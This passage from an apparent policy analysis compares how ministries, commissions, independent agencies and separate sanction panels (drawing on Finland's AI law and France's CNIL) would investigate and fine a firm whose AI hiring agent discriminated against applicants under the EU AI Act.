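A government that promotes its own industry could also use this procedure to protect a firm. If a neighbouring country banned the agent first, the firm's home authority could object. In a country where the minister is the supervisor, the objection would come from the person responsible for helping the firm sell abroad. The Commission might still uphold the ban, but the objection would delay action in the rest of the EU.

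### The fine and the appeal

A firm of this size pays at most €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide sales, whichever is lower, so the ceiling here is €1.2 million. If a large group owned the firm, the higher figure would apply and the ceiling would be at least €15 million. The authority must also consider whether the firm reported the incident itself and whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct. The firm risks a separate fine of up to €400,000 if it gives false or misleading answers.

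A minister may avoid fining a local employer, or may want a large fine just before an election, and neither has much to do with the agent. The commission's members share the blame for a decision, but the staff who drafted the proposal work for a ministry with its own view of the firm, and an outside member may have to explain her vote to the regulator that sent her. The agency's head is more independent of the government but has to judge whether the firm is at fault after months of hearing from the engineers that it is.

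Each design therefore gives the firm a different argument on appeal. Against the ministry, it can argue that a minister who promotes business cannot be impartial, whether the bias is for or against the firm. Against the commission, it can cite the Austrian case on borrowed staff, though with less force than in data protection. Against the agency, it can argue that one person investigated, prosecuted and judged. The firm will also attack the measurements, which the agency is much better placed to defend because the people who ran the test can explain it to the court.

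### If the model's maker also built the agent

Now suppose the model's maker also built and sells the agent that the supermarket uses. The AI Office then has exclusive competence over the maker, and the incident report goes to Brussels. The AI Office passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the maker or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the women applied for jobs.

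The national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and the suspected breaches, and gives "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. This is hard for an authority that cannot demand the company's data. If it sends the request on 1 June, the AI Office must say by 1 October whether it will act. If the AI Office agrees, it opens an investigation that has no deadline. At the pace of the Commission's case against Temu, a fine would come around May 2030. If the AI Office declines, it must give reasons, and Article 75 gives the national authority no way to contest them.

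The applicants can also complain to the AI Office directly. The national authority still supervises the supermarket and could order it to have a person review every rejection, which might help the applicants sooner than anything the AI Office does. But the authority would have to repeat the order for every other employer that uses the agent.

Data protection law offers another way to reach the maker, because it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Its penalties can be large. In August 2026 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, reported a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber over automated decisions about its drivers.

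The three designs differ much less in this version, since each can mainly write a letter and wait. The agency would write a better letter and could also lend engineers to the case, because the AI Office may appoint experts from national authorities with their agreement. The AI Office may also ask an authority to inspect premises on its behalf. The minister, usually not the boldest of the three, might be so here because the company is probably foreign, unless the company's home government has been threatening tariffs.

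### Leaving the fine to a separate panel

The head of the agency could investigate and order corrections but leave fines to people who had no part in the investigation. Finland's AI law, Act 1377/2025, divides the work this way (Suomen säädöskokoelma, *Laki eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta*, 2025). The Data Protection Ombudsman, a single official, supervises hiring systems. A sanctions board attached to Traficom, the transport and communications agency, decides every fine on the supervising authority's proposal. The board can accept, raise or lower the proposed amount, or impose no fine. If the vote is tied, the milder outcome applies.

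The government had wanted the panel to decide only large fines. Its bill let each authority impose fines of up to €100,000 alone, and an earlier draft had set the limit at €300,000, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Draft Government Proposal on the Implementation of EU's AI Act Published*. Parliament's constitutional law committee objected that a single official might then decide a fine and that practice could vary between authorities, and it asked for a lower threshold (Perustuslakivaliokunta, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle EU:n tekoälyasetusta täydentäväksi lainsäädännöksi*, 2025). The economic affairs committee removed the threshold altogether (Talousvaliokunta, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle EU:n tekoälyasetusta täydentäväksi lainsäädännöksi*, 2025).

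The separation is only partial. The supervising authorities name the officials who sit on the board for three years. A member named by the authority that proposed the fine must be present, and the act does not stop that member from voting. In the hiring case, that member would be the Ombudsman's nominee, who is also the board's deputy chair.

Finnish law would also make it hard to fine the hiring firm for what it did to the applicants. The act lists the failings that can lead to a fine, and the government left out duties that depend on open or qualitative criteria. A firm can be fined for having no risk management system, skipping required tests or not correcting a fault it has noticed, but not for selling an agent that is too inaccurate or was trained on biased data. This makes some sense, because part-time members can judge whether a test took place more reliably than whether an agent was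 accurate enough. But a firm that ran every required test and still sold a discriminatory agent might escape an AI Act fine, though not a corrective order.

France's CNIL separates the roles more thoroughly. CNIL (2026) describes a college of 18 members, six of them from the country's high courts. Staff investigate, and the president then closes the case, orders the organisation to comply or refers the case to a "restricted committee". This committee has five members and a chair, who may not be the CNIL's president. According to CNIL's *The steps of the procedure of sanction* (2020), the president also names a rapporteur from among the members outside the committee. The rapporteur writes a report proposing a penalty, the organisation responds, and the committee decides.

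Since 2022, France has let the chair of the sanctioning committee, or one other member, decide simple cases alone, with fines of up to €20,000. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports 67 such penalties in 2025 and 16 from the full committee. The Finnish objection to a lone official is weaker here, because the person who decides belongs to the sanctioning committee and did not run the investigation.

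The extra stage, from naming the rapporteur to the decision, took about eight and a half months in a case against RATP, the Paris transport operator (CNIL, 2021), and 18 months in a case against Cegedim Santé, a medical software company (CNIL, 2024). The Cegedim Santé case had already lasted almost three years when the president named the rapporteur, so the separate committee explains only about a third of the total time.

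If the agency referred the hiring firm to such a panel in August 2028, a fine would come between April 2029 and February 2030, assuming similar delays. The wait would do little harm to applicants if the corrective order had already stopped the automatic rejections. The procedure also gives companies more grounds for challenging a fine. In cases before the Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, companies contesting CNIL fines objected that the law did not require the CNIL to tell them of their right to remain silent.

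A panel would help the ministry unit least, because it can rule only on cases sent to it, and the minister's officials would still choose those cases. Poland's commission already roughly separates investigating from deciding, but its investigators are the ministry's own staff. The agency would gain the most, because its head could order the firm in June to stop the automatic rejections and leave the fine to panel members who had not spent the spring with the engineers.
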